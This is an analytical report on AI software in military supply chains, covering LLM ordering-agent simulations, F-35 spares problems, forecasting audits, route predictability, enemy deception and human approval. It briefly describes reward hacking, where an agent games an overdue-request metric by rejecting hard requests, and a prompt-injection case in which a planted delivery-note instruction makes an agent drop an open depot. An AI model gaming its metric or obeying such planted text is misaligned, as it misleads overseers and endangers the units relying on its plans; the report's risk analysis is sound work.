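Training also carries the risk that a model rewarded for results will find an unintended way to earn the reward, which the US standards agency NIST calls "reward hacking". An agent rewarded for having few overdue requests, for example, could learn to reject any request that it can't fill quickly. This risk doesn't show up in the Beer Game because training there directly reduces the cost that matters, whereas a depot has no perfect measure of performance.

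### Newer models, larger swings

Long and colleagues tested models that were mostly small and are now at least a year old. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) ran a similar test on three newer small models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash), all set to reason only briefly. Four companies again formed a chain, and customers bought about 12 units in each of 12 periods. The game blocked any order that exceeded a company's cash, its supplier's capacity or a truckload of 60 units.

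The agents rarely broke these limits. The game blocked nine of their 864 decisions, nearly all for lack of cash, and the retailers filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game. But the agents' orders fluctuated widely. At the end of the chain farthest from customers, the variance of orders averaged between 13 and 179 times that of customer demand, depending on the model and on whether there was a fire at the supplier's plant.

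Amar also tested two fixed rules. With the simpler one, each company orders exactly what its own customer ordered, and the swings hardly grew unless there was a fire. A textbook rule that refills stock to a target amplified them about 41-fold without a fire, so AI agents aren't the only cause of the problem. However, the agent-run chains finished with less money than the chains using fixed rules in five of six comparisons. Two of the models often ordered nothing for a while and then a large batch, even though the game charges no fee for each order. Steady demand favors the simpler rule, which would do badly if a company had to build up stock before a surge.

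Repeating the games changed the results a lot. In one game with a fire, GPT-6 Luna's orders at the supplier had 8 times the variance of customer demand. In a rerun with the same customers and the same fire, they had 134 times the variance. In the second batch of games, Luna's swings at the factory were about six times as large with the fire as without it, but in the first batch the fire made almost no difference. Amar concludes that three games per condition are far too few. An army that chose its logistics software after one or two exercises would have even less evidence.

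In the test's first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions never arrived because the model reached its length limit before giving an answer. The game treated each missing answer as an order of zero, and at first also logged it as a rule violation. A military system with the same flaw couldn't distinguish a unit whose software had crashed from a unit that needed no supplies.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents produced a clear bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier studies. Together with the students' results, this suggests that agents can beat untrained people at routine ordering. Simple formulas, which armies already have, are harder for agents to beat.

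### A typhoon that may not come

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) describes the simulation closest to prepositioning, in which AI agents receive a storm warning. It adds a port to the Beer Game, between the importer and an overseas factory. On day 11, all four companies learn that there is a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port. On day 15, the estimate changes to 70% or 30%. If the port closes, it does so on day 17 for three days. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer has only days 11 and 12 to order extra stock that will arrive before a closure.

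Customers buy four units a day on average, so a closure would leave the importer about 12 units short. The expected shortage after the first warning is 0.5 × 12 = 6 units. As a benchmark, Joo and colleagues tested a formula that adds the expected shortage to the target stock. The AI agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain using the formula. Most of them also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly.

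On average, the warning raised costs for every AI-run chain, although the increase was statistically significant for only two of the four models. The same warning slightly lowered costs for the best formula. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably reduce costs for any AI-run chain. The warnings stated the risk accurately, since those that gave a 70% chance of closure came true 70% of the time.

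These results depend on the prices in the game, where a day's shortage costs only twice as much as a day's storage. At those prices, an agent minimizes costs by accepting about a one-in-three chance of a shortage (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.0)). If a shortage cost 99 times as much as storage, which may still be too low for blood, the acceptable chance would fall to 1%, and large extra orders would make much more sense. The agents' timing and placement would still be poor, since stock that arrives after the port closes is no use during the closure.

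### Spare parts for the wrong jet

The F-35 fighter's designers wanted its Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to track parts and generate supply orders automatically. In real use, the software relied on bad records and created extra work. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on workarounds and other extra tasks, roughly the full-time work of 22 people, according to *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

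Every F-35 part has an electronic record, and if one is wrong or missing, ALIS, the jet's logistics software, can signal that the jet should not fly. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that these signals sometimes grounded aircraft that were ready to fly. Users at all five bases GAO visited complained of bad records, and one base had up to 400 such problems in a week. Squadron leaders there commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 flagged records, according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *F-35's ALIS software updates, indecision, culture clash* (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one commander said his squadron would accept the risk and fly anyway in a war.

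Bad records would have grounded more usable jets if squadron leaders couldn't have overruled ALIS. But routinely overruling it is dangerous, because leaders can easily miss one correct warning among 20 false ones.

The Pentagon has been upgrading ALIS since 2020 and now calls it the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon measure the system's performance. In April 2026, the Pentagon showed that it had a process for doing this and for tracking the system's effect on the fleet, and GAO closed the recommendation. The new measurements should show whether the system's records are improving, but the process alone isn't evidence of improvement.

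The F-35 has also had trouble with prepositioning. A deploying unit takes a package of spares to last its first 20 days. The military orders that package two to three years ahead, based on the aircraft it is buying at the time and a forecast of which parts will fail. For the Marines' first deployments at sea in 2018, 382 of the 886 parts in the USS Wasp's package (43%) and 339 of the 768 in the USS Essex's (44%) did not fit the jets that deployed.

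Engineers were still redesigning the F-35, and the jets had changed since the Wasp's parts package was ordered. A fleet of just over 350 aircraft had at least 39 different combinations of parts. To fill the package, the program took 187 parts from a Marine base at Iwakuni, Japan. While the Wasp was deployed, the squadron at Iwakuni had only about 46% of the critical parts it needed in stock and waited an average of 12 days for parts from elsewhere. In the two-stage model's terms, recourse was possible, but it left another unit with fewer parts. The Air Force had a similar mismatch before a deployment to Japan and sent older, less capable jets because they fitted the parts.

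Software might well have prevented this, because a computer can easily compare a parts list with the aircraft about to leave, but it would need correct records of both. In 2019 the Pentagon did not know all the F-35 spares it had bought, where they were or what they had cost. In October 2022, according to GAO, over 19,000 spares were still waiting for the program office to decide what to do with them, and some had waited as long as five years.

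The Pentagon accepted the criticism of the packages. The program's head, Vice Adm. Mathias Winter, said upgrades would make the jets more alike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Hits F-35 Readiness, Blames Parts Pipeline*. The Pentagon aimed to have a process for updating the packages by August 2020, Aviation Week's *U.S. Marine Corps Deploying Incompatible F-35 Spare Parts* reported. Since 2021, the main support contract has required a review before every deployment. But in August 2026, the plan for modeling the packages and updating them every year was still awaiting final approval, according to GAO.

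### When the target is wrong

Another F-35 problem came from a number that people entered. A computer model calculates how many spares to buy, and planners had set it to allow 20% of the fleet to be idle for lack of parts. They expected maintenance to ground another 10%, so at best 70% of the jets could fly a mission, while the secretary of defense wanted 80%. Reaching 80% meant lowering the allowance for missing parts to 10%, which would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars more at the start. A better algorithm could not have closed that gap, because the model was already calculating spares correctly for the figure planners had entered.

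The rules for allocating scarce parts also needed correcting. They gave low priority to refilling the spares package of the Air Force unit in Japan, although it was deployed. This contributed to parts shortages that grounded its jets more than 30% of the time over a month. The contractor's staff were applying the rules, but software could have applied them the same way. After Air Force leaders telephoned the program office, a manager told the contractor to depart from the rules. The program office issued clearer rules in October 2019, including a way to request exceptions.

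Shortages of F-35 parts have lasted for years. The jets were idle for lack of parts nearly 30% of the time from May to November 2018 and about 27% of the time in 2022, according to Air Force Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023). GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the jets could fly at least one kind of mission 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021, but 44% of the time in fiscal year 2025.

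Repairs are slow, manufacturers can't make enough of some parts, and corrosion takes jets out of service, so it would be unfair to blame supply software for most of that decline. Air Force officials also say the program accepted new jets that couldn't yet fly missions because of software delays. But the program office says that for years it underestimated how many spares the fleet would need. It now wants about $13.7 billion more through 2031, partly for spares and better modeling of them, and hopes to have 80% of the jets ready by 2030.

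### A forecast multiplied by nine

The Defense Logistics Agency uses forecasts from the military services to help decide which parts to buy. The Army's forecasts for its repair depots come from software called the Logistics Modernization Program, which combines the repairs planned for each depot with a list of the parts each repair needs. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) compared those forecasts with what the Army ordered in fiscal year 2021.

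The Army ordered only about 40% of the parts it had forecast, by value. It forecast $339 million of parts but never ordered $202 million of them. Of the $284 million it did order, $148 million was for parts it hadn't forecast. By the logistics agency's own measure, the Army's forecasts were 20% accurate on average.

The other services did even worse by value. They forecast $796 million of parts and did not order $767 million of them, so they ordered less than 4% of what they had forecast. The auditors took these figures from the agency's data and did not check the other services' forecasting themselves. They also cite a 2020 Pentagon memo stating that the agency's own models, based on past orders, were more accurate than the services' forecasts. The services know their repair plans, and the agency's models mostly don't use that information, so it seems to have been unreliable or badly used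 by the services.

A fault in the parts list made the Army's software multiply its forecasts for some Abrams tank parts by nine. Depot staff thought the error began in March 2019, but nobody corrected it until auditors' questions led staff to it in January 2022. It inflated the forecasts for 33 items by $7.4 million, and the agency bought $517,831 too much of one of them. Staff fixed the numbers but could not explain the fault.

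People had several chances to find the mistake. In nine months of the 2021 fiscal year, the agency questioned the forecast for one of these parts, a shock absorber housing. Depot staff checked the forecast only against the program that had produced it, which was unlikely to reveal a mistake in the program. The agency accepted the staff's answer in seven of those months. The auditors could not trace the causes of most other errors, because the software keeps changing its data and doesn't save the old versions.

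Some of the errors had little to do with software. One depot forecast that it would need 283 sheaths for helicopter rotor blades but ordered 77, partly because managers had cut the planned work by 68 blades. The same depot forecast a need for 162 bearing assemblies and received none, because contracts the agency had signed in 2019 took almost two years to produce any. The depot built its own from smaller parts, which cost about $2.8 million extra.

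The Pentagon's logistics office agreed to all the recommendations, which included setting accuracy goals and keeping records of how the software makes each forecast. The Army agreed with the recommendations but disputed the findings, arguing that the auditors had not allowed enough for changes outside the forecasters' control. That argument is fair for the rotor blades but not for the tank parts. According to the DoD Inspector General, six recommendations were still open in February 2026, and four were past the deadlines the Pentagon had set.

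The inspector general had also criticized the Army's forecasts in 2014, and a later audit found a similar problem with parts for the M88, a vehicle that recovers damaged tanks. The Army had some parts that nobody wanted and too few of some essential ones, according to *IG tells Army to keep a better eye on spare parts* (Minadeo, 2025).

### From peacetime to war

Bad records and outdated parts lists will probably be more common in war, because crews will repair vehicles with whatever fits and units will receive replacements that differ from what they lost. The errors in the Abrams tank's parts list arose in a quiet depot, where there were years to correct them, but a brigade in combat may need the right part the same day.

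The accuracy scores are less useful for judging how forecasts would perform in war, because they count every unused part as a mistake. The agency's staff told the auditors that forecasters tend to ask for too much. In peacetime that wastes money, but if a war had begun in 2021, the Army might have needed some of the $202 million in parts that it never ordered. A program trained to improve its peacetime accuracy could cut the surplus that an army relies on when fighting starts.

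Average costs are also a poor guide, because an army fights each campaign only once. If ten brigades each had their own copy of the software, and each copy had a 1 in 30 chance of a run as bad as GPT-5 mini's worst, the chance of at least one such run would be 1 − (29/30)¹⁰, or about 29%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but all ten could fail at once if they received the same false report.

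## How could an enemy exploit or misread what the software does?

An enemy could learn where the software tends to send supplies and attack there, or feed it false information so that it sends them to the wrong place. The enemy could also mistake a precautionary delivery for preparation to attack, and strike first. Simulations have measured the harm from predictable routes fairly well. There is less evidence on false data and misreading, and it consists mostly of officials' warnings, one small experiment and some history.

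### The same road every time

In September 2026 General Reed of US Transportation Command warned that the military had made its supply lines easy to attack. DefenseScoop reports that he described systems built for "a secure, trusted environment", with just-in-time deliveries and little waste. He called this a "self-induced vulnerability" because an enemy can study regular deliveries, and AI makes them easier to study.

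The Defense Logistics Agency prefers deterministic planning models, which are easier to test. But an enemy with a good map and similar software could work out the same plan.

Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, measured how much a supply vehicle loses by being predictable. Working with the US Office of Naval Research, they modeled each trip as a game in which the supplier picks a route and the enemy spends a limited budget attacking stretches of road. The enemy knows how the supplier chooses routes but not which one it has chosen that day. In the game, a vehicle has a 50% chance of surviving an attack on a bridge and an 80% chance elsewhere.

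The table shows a vehicle's chance of getting through when facing the strongest enemy tested. The cautious route is a single route chosen to limit attacks on bridges.

| Trip | Fastest route every time | Cautious route every time | Randomized routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 8% | 20% | 71% |

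On the fastest route from Miramar, the enemy can attack five bridges. The vehicle has a 50% chance of surviving each attack, so its chance of getting through is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The paper's 70% for the alternative looks too high, because the paper also gives the vehicle a 14% chance of meeting no attack on this trip and an 86% chance of meeting one at a bridge. Its chance of getting through is then 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 57%, still about 18 times its chance on the fastest route.

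The figures for fixed routes assume that the enemy already knows the route, so they apply better to the tenth convoy on a route than to the first. In an earlier model, from *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments* (2012), the enemy learns a fixed route after many trips but can never be certain of ambushing a convoy that chooses its route at random.

Randomizing routes helps less where there are few roads. On the trip from Twentynine Palms, a vehicle was almost certain to be attacked at least once at all but the lowest enemy strength, because the road network has bottlenecks that are hard to avoid.

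### What randomness costs

Reed's remedy, "randomized push logistics", would have AI vary the routes. He gave no estimate of the cost, but a related simulation did.

*Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) modelled supply around occupied Mariupol, with Russia using a train, a truck and a plane to deliver supplies and Ukraine cutting its links. The best plan for a world without attacks scored 1.60 on a measure of how much demand it met, but zero once Ukraine cut two links. A randomized plan designed for two cuts scored 1.04 under the same attack and 1.44 without an attack, 10% below the best plan. On a map of southern England with Second World War railways, the same precaution lowered the score without an attack by about a quarter.

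Overestimating the enemy did less harm than underestimating it. When Ukraine cut two links, a plan designed for three cuts scored 0.99, while a plan designed for one scored 0.78.

Choosing at random among sensible plans is not enough. The researchers tried a simple method that finds several good plans with little overlap and picks one by chance. It always scored less than half as much as the calculated mix on the English map, and at most 69% as much on the Ukrainian map. The calculated mix is less random than a commander might expect, because one of the English trains runs essentially the same route in every plan.

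These scores measure only the goods delivered, but units would also have to cope with irregular arrivals. If Bravo Company burns 200 gallons of fuel an hour and its tanker may come at any time in a six-hour window, it needs up to 1,200 gallons more on hand than with a fixed appointment. That extra fuel has to be stored near the front, where the enemy can hit it. Random orders are also harder to check, because a planner who sees a convoy taking an odd route can't easily tell whether the software generated the route or somebody has tampered with the plan.

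Both Columbia University simulations concern moving vehicles. Randomness does much less to protect a depot, which stays in one place for months and gives an enemy time to find it. In the August 2026 simulation of bases in the Pacific, an enemy that could see the stocks attacked the base that held them. Moving stocks at random would use fuel and crews' time, so spreading them out until no single site is an especially good target probably makes more sense.

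### Reports that move supplies

US doctrine defines military deception by what the enemy does as a result. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes the aim as misleading an enemy's decision makers into "specific actions (or inactions)" that help the deceiver. When software acts on reports without human approval, a false report doesn't have to convince a person and only has to be in a form the software accepts.

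In the two-island example, one false report left the force 96 worse off. An enemy who knew the software's thresholds roughly could try to push an estimate just past one of them. In a pull system the enemy might fake a request, and in a push system it might fake the signs of a coming battle. Either way, supplies leave the units that need them and may pile up where the enemy can attack.

An AI agent that overreacts is easier for an enemy to exploit. The agents in Joo and colleagues' typhoon simulation ordered far too much after an accurate warning, and a false warning that looked the same would presumably have had the same effect.

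People don't reliably spot deception either. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an experiment in which a team playing the enemy attempted nine feints, or moves meant to draw attention to the wrong place. Planning software called RAID identified four of them and human staff identified three. With only nine feints, that difference could easily be chance. The test was also easy, since all the enemy's forces were visible. It concerned troop movements, and a false fuel request might be easier or harder to catch.

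### Bad data and hidden instructions

An enemy with access to the computers could change the data itself. Reed said that foes might use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". In June 2026 Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition and logistics, said the service still had to work out how to control the "trust and validity" of its data, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026). Neither man gave an example of an attack.

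*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which attackers slip forged pictures into the commercial satellite images their opponent uses. The opponent's commanders then underestimate the forces in one area and suffer heavy losses there. Logistics software that uses such images to determine which bridges are standing or which roads are clear would be vulnerable to the same attack.

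The accidental fault in the US Army's forecasts for Abrams tank parts lasted almost three years, and is the best evidence of how long corrupted data could persist. The depot's check relied on the program that had produced the forecasts, so it would not expose a deliberate change either.

AI agents are also vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. If a supplier's delivery note contains an instruction to treat an open depot as closed, the agent may obey and leave the depot out of its plans. Its log would then show a series of valid requests to other programs. The harm depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent only drafts plans, a planner may catch the error, but an agent that can issue orders will dispatch trucks based on the bad plan.

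### Six hours without a report

Jamming can cause the software to make mistakes even while it keeps running. Shannon Judd of Amazon's cloud company, AWS, who spoke on the same panel as Ingraham, said that systems designed 30 years ago assumed a working network and reliable GPS. She said industry was now building AI tools for times when, for example, a satellite link gets jammed. Such tools can keep calculating, but without any readings that the jamming blocked.

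Suppose Bravo has 3,600 gallons above its reserve when jamming begins. After six hours, software that still assumes 200 gallons an hour shows 2,400 gallons, enough for 12 more hours. If Bravo has been fighting and burning 300 gallons an hour, it has only 1,800, enough for six. The software will show a tanker due in ten hours as early, but it will arrive four hours after Bravo starts using its reserve.

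An enemy could also jam only the units it is attacking. If the software treated a missing report as an order of zero, as Amar's game did, it would send supplies to the units that could still report, which would be under less pressure.

### Blood near the border

Intelligence analysts watch supplies because armies need them before they can attack. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022) reported that three US officials said on January 28, 2022, that Russia had moved blood and other medical supplies close to Ukraine. Russia already had more than 100,000 troops near the border, and it invaded on February 24.

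In the full Reuters report, carried by VOA, retired US general Ben Hodges said that having blood supplies in place didn't guarantee an attack, but "you would not execute another attack unless you have that in hand". Blood is also a stronger sign of an attack than most supplies because it keeps for only about six weeks.

Others read the report of Russian blood supplies on Ukraine's border differently. The analyst Michael Kofman saw key indicators of a large operation but noted that some were missing, such as the arrival of personnel to join what Russia had already prepositioned, according to The Jewish Press (2022). An official told CNN's Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance that the blood was one element among many and not an absolute indicator. Ukraine's defence ministry said its monitoring had found no such activity and called the story psychological warfare meant to spread panic, according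 to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*. Ukraine's leaders had reasons to want calm, because talk of war was hurting the economy.

People had presumably ordered those supplies forward, and the Americans were trying to infer what those people intended. Software that moves blood supplies forward whenever tension rises would make such inferences much less reliable.

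In an invented example, analysts think there is a 50% chance that a neighbour will attack. An army that plans to attack always moves blood supplies forward, while an army that is bluffing or exercising does so 20% of the time. If analysts see blood arrive, their estimate rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. If the neighbour then adopts cautious software that moves blood forward in 80% of the crises in which the neighbour has no plan to attack, the same delivery should raise the estimate only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%, but analysts who don't know about the software will still estimate 83%.

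The neighbour could announce that its software makes such moves as a precaution, but an army planning a surprise attack would say the same. A detailed announcement would also help an enemy predict the next delivery. Reed's randomized supply makes convoys harder to ambush by sending them unannounced on changing routes, but a nervous country nearby may think the army is hiding preparations for an attack.

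### Two programs watching each other

The danger grows if both sides use software that responds to the other's stocks. Suppose side A's program moves 20 pallets towards the border after a storm warning, and each program responds to the other's moves by moving half as many pallets. B sends 10, A adds 5, B adds 2.5, and the moves keep shrinking until the two sides have moved a combined total of about 40 pallets.

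If each program instead responds with a move 20% larger than the other's last one, the moves are 20, 24, 28.8, 34.6 and 41.5 pallets, and the two sides have sent about 149 pallets to the border between them. Neither side has decided to attack, and each program is following a rule that probably seemed prudent to the officer who set it. The moves shrink toward zero only if the product of the two response rates (1.2 each here) is less than 1. Neither army can check this alone, because it doesn't know the other's rate.

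Supplies move much more slowly than software calculates. Trucks take hours or days and ships take weeks, so leaders would usually have time to notice the pattern and telephone each other. But a few days may not be enough. Armies in 1914 took roughly that long to reach a border by rail, and leaders still failed to prevent war.

### The timetables of 1914

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Europe's great powers went to war within six weeks. A well-known explanation is mobilization, which meant calling up reservists and taking them to the border by train. Gavin sets out the reasoning in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia, which mobilized more slowly, was ready to fight. The plan could fail if Russia got a head start, so every day of Russian preparation put pressure on Germany to act. The railway schedules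 were rigid, and one country's mobilization gave the others a reason to begin theirs.

The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that preparing for war in 1914 took the same steps as launching one, so an enemy couldn't tell the difference. He argued that stopping halfway was also dangerous, because it left an army in disorder. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026) quotes the book at length.

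In the closest parallel to prepositioning, Russia's government approved early measures on July 24 and 25, 1914, that would let it mobilize faster later. Marc Trachtenberg describes them in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Russia tried to keep the measures secret, but German generals learned of them, and on July 28 their chief, Moltke, wrote that Germany's position was getting worse by the day. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30. The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that leaders tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

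Many historians now think this explanation goes too far. Gavin writes that "Railways did not cause World War I" and blames political rivalries. Europe had come through several dangerous crises in the previous decade without a general war. Leaders also gave up military speed for political reasons. France's president kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accident could make France look like the aggressor, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. The plans were also less fixed than the word "timetable" suggests. *War Planning* describes anxious officials making last-minute reversals and improvising major changes.

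Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the forum, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement, which would make the exact order of the mobilizations a distraction. Trachtenberg calls the argument that Russia's mobilization cut diplomacy short "largely correct", but points out that the fear of war had started the serious diplomacy. At three in the morning on July 30, after learning that Russia had partly mobilized, Germany's chancellor pressed Austria to negotiate.

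Given the historians' objections, supply software seems less likely to start a war between two countries that have no political reason to fight. But when countries are already close to war, preparations can still look like an attack and shorten the time for talks. Software is easier to stop than a railway mobilization because it can cancel an order in seconds, but once a ship has unloaded its ammunition, canceling the order can't undo the signal to the other country.

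Human approval doesn't protect against misreading if the person giving it doesn't see how a move will look to the other side. People approved the crucial steps in 1914, and Schelling quotes the historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance" of national leaders about the mobilization systems they relied on. A planner who approves a shipment of blood because the forecast is sound could also fail to see how an enemy will interpret it.

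Trachtenberg argues that military preparations can persuade an opponent to negotiate because they show that leaders are willing to run a risk. If software makes such preparations routinely, an opponent may mistake a delivery for a threat that no leader intended, or dismiss a real warning as the software's usual behaviour.

### Stocks that help keep the peace

Leaving supplies far from the front can be dangerous too. If an enemy expects heavy equipment to take weeks to cross the Pacific, it may attack in the hope of winning before the equipment arrives. Forward stocks make such an attack less attractive, and Lynch and colleagues list deterrence as one of their benefits. On this view, software that quickly fills gaps in those stocks makes war less likely, and a rule that delays every move in a crisis could raise the risk of the attack it was meant to prevent.

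Schelling thought the danger in a crisis depends on how much each side gains by striking first, which suggests a way to tell whether forward stocks will calm a crisis or worsen it. One huge depot within missile range gives the enemy a reason to destroy it early and its owner a reason to use the supplies before losing them. Smaller stocks at many sites are harder to destroy in a single attack, so their owner can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Schelling was writing mainly about nuclear forces, but he applied the same reasoning to Israel's army reserves, which the country can't keep mobilized for long.

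Spreading stocks out helps with both deterrence and crisis stability, and makes each site a less valuable target. But a program set only to minimize delivery time would tend to put everything as far forward as it could, because its objective function doesn't include how an enemy might interpret the move.

Simulations have tested supply moves against an enemy, but they have not settled whether such moves escalate a crisis. The Columbia studies and the August 2026 placement study build the enemy's attack into their models, so the results can show how much a predictable plan loses but not whether it provoked the attack. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) examines escalation when AI models make a country's military and diplomatic decisions, not how a rival's officers would interpret a convoy of blood and fuel. A wargame could test that by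 giving several teams the same crisis and the same troop movements, changing only the supplies, and telling some of the teams that software had sent them.

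## Does human approval improve supply decisions?

Human approval makes some supply decisions better and others worse. It has helped most when people knew something the software didn't and had time to think, and least with long runs of routine requests, which people tend to approve without checking carefully. Most of the evidence comes from studies of shops, classrooms and programmers, because the military experiments have tested decisions about targets rather than supplies.

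### One minute per order

The Defense Logistics Agency places about 10,000 automated orders a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks and approving about 480 orders each. A minute is long enough to notice an absurd price, but probably not to find out whether a workshop needs 50 pumps. At ten minutes an order, the agency would need about 208 people.

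Approval also takes time from people outside the supply office. When an Army unit wants a spare part from a stockroom that doesn't normally serve it, the commander typically has to provide a newly signed signature card and paperwork signed by four people, including the brigade's budget officer (Walsh, 2026, *Distribution Requirements Planning*). Walsh, who runs maintenance for an engineer battalion, says most commanders can't keep doing this for many parts. Vehicles can then wait months for a manufacturer to deliver a part that another unit has on its shelves.

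For large plans, speed is a weaker argument against approval. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), one commander says AI gets his staff to "meaningful conversations sooner". If software takes minutes to draft a plan that used to take three days, the staff can spend an hour arguing about it and still finish much earlier.

Lost communications are a better argument for letting software act without approval, but software that can't reach the approver may also be cut off from its data. Adarryl Roberts of the Defense Logistics Agency warned that enemies can disable AI tools by targeting their connections, Mahoney reports. An army could instead let an officer at the unit approve deliveries, but that officer would not know what other units need.

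Another argument against requiring human approval is that planners get attached to their own plans, which Lt. Col. James Toomey of Northern Command hopes software will offset. He also told Federal News Network in August 2026 that a group without enough expertise may examine a plan only superficially, and that a deployment plan can have thousands of rows. These are good reasons to let software compare the options but weaker reasons to drop approval, because the officer who approves a plan doesn't have to be one of the people who wrote it.

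One argument for keeping human approval is that a person may know something missing from the data, such as an attack at dawn that nobody has entered into the system. A person can also question the goal itself, for example when a program set to minimize cost puts all its stocks next to the enemy. And an army can hold an officer, but not software, responsible for a bad decision.

### Old parts and new parts

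Some of the best evidence on overriding software comes from an American chain that sells car parts. An algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from its stores, but the company's buyers, known as merchants, rejected more than half of the recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested how these overrides affected profit. The company followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

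The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of the parts were older. New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to use, but the merchants could ask suppliers. Suppliers see early demand because they also sell to the manufacturers whose dealers do warranty repairs.

A supply planner is in a similar position when a new vehicle arrives or a war begins. But the planner needs a source as good as the merchants' suppliers, and in the first week of a war there may not be one. Profit is also an imperfect guide for an army, which deliberately keeps many rarely needed parts that would lose a shop money.

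*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports a later experiment in which 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used for 17,476 products. Profit was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention.

Merchants' changes to the top-earning 10% of products produced about two-thirds of the net gain, while their changes to some low-earning products reduced profit. By these figures, the merchants would have gained about 7% more by adjusting only the top 30% of products than they did by adjusting everything. Their changes cut the squared forecasting error for new products by about 60% but barely affected it for established ones.

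The two experiments used different tools for different decisions, so it isn't certain why the merchants lost money in one and made money in the other. But correcting a forecast is probably easier than working out the best stock level. A military planner could likewise tell the software that Bravo will attack at dawn and let it recalculate the deliveries, instead of rewriting the schedule by hand.

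People also change orders for reasons unrelated to better information. Store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) kept putting off orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it didn't. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who overrode a stocking model. Their overrides reduced stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, whose owners preferred to carry less. For the independent stores, the managers often left out products that would probably have sold.

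Walsh's plan for sharing spare parts could have the same problem. It would let a commander refuse to give another unit a part that an upcoming mission may need. The commander has information that the software lacks, but also has a reason to keep every part. It would be better to ask an officer responsible for both units.

Sometimes a program can learn what people know. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* describes store managers who improved on an automated system by moving orders from busy days to quiet ones, because the system ignored the work of handling the goods. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' habits and did better than the managers.

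### The order that never arrives

Baek, Fu and colleagues tested approval more directly in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). In a classroom experiment, 69 people each played up to three inventory games based on real sales data, with a different division of work in each game. The table gives the average profit-based scores.

| Who decided each order | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard formula | 0.376 |
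| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| An AI agent that used the formula | 0.482 |
| The same agent, with optional human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision with the agent's help scored about 11% more than the agent alone. People were especially useful in a game where some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting the lost goods as on their way, and the agent didn't always detect the error, but many people noticed it and ordered more. Supply software would make the same mistake if it still counted a destroyed convoy as on its way.

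Occasional guidance didn't help, which is a problem for any plan to have people supervise from a distance. Baek and colleagues say a better model or a better way of giving guidance might change this result. The players also had an easier job than the agency's approvers would, since they managed one product and placed one order at a time. Baek and colleagues cite a review of many experiments which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. They also cite research at four companies, where small changes people made to a computer's forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large changes tended to help. This may be because people make large changes only when they have a good reason.

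### What cadets do with bad advice

A common worry about human approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines this bias in incidents involving cars, airliners and military air defenses. Recent experiments suggest that soldiers are less prone to it than many critics assume, at least in decisions about targets.

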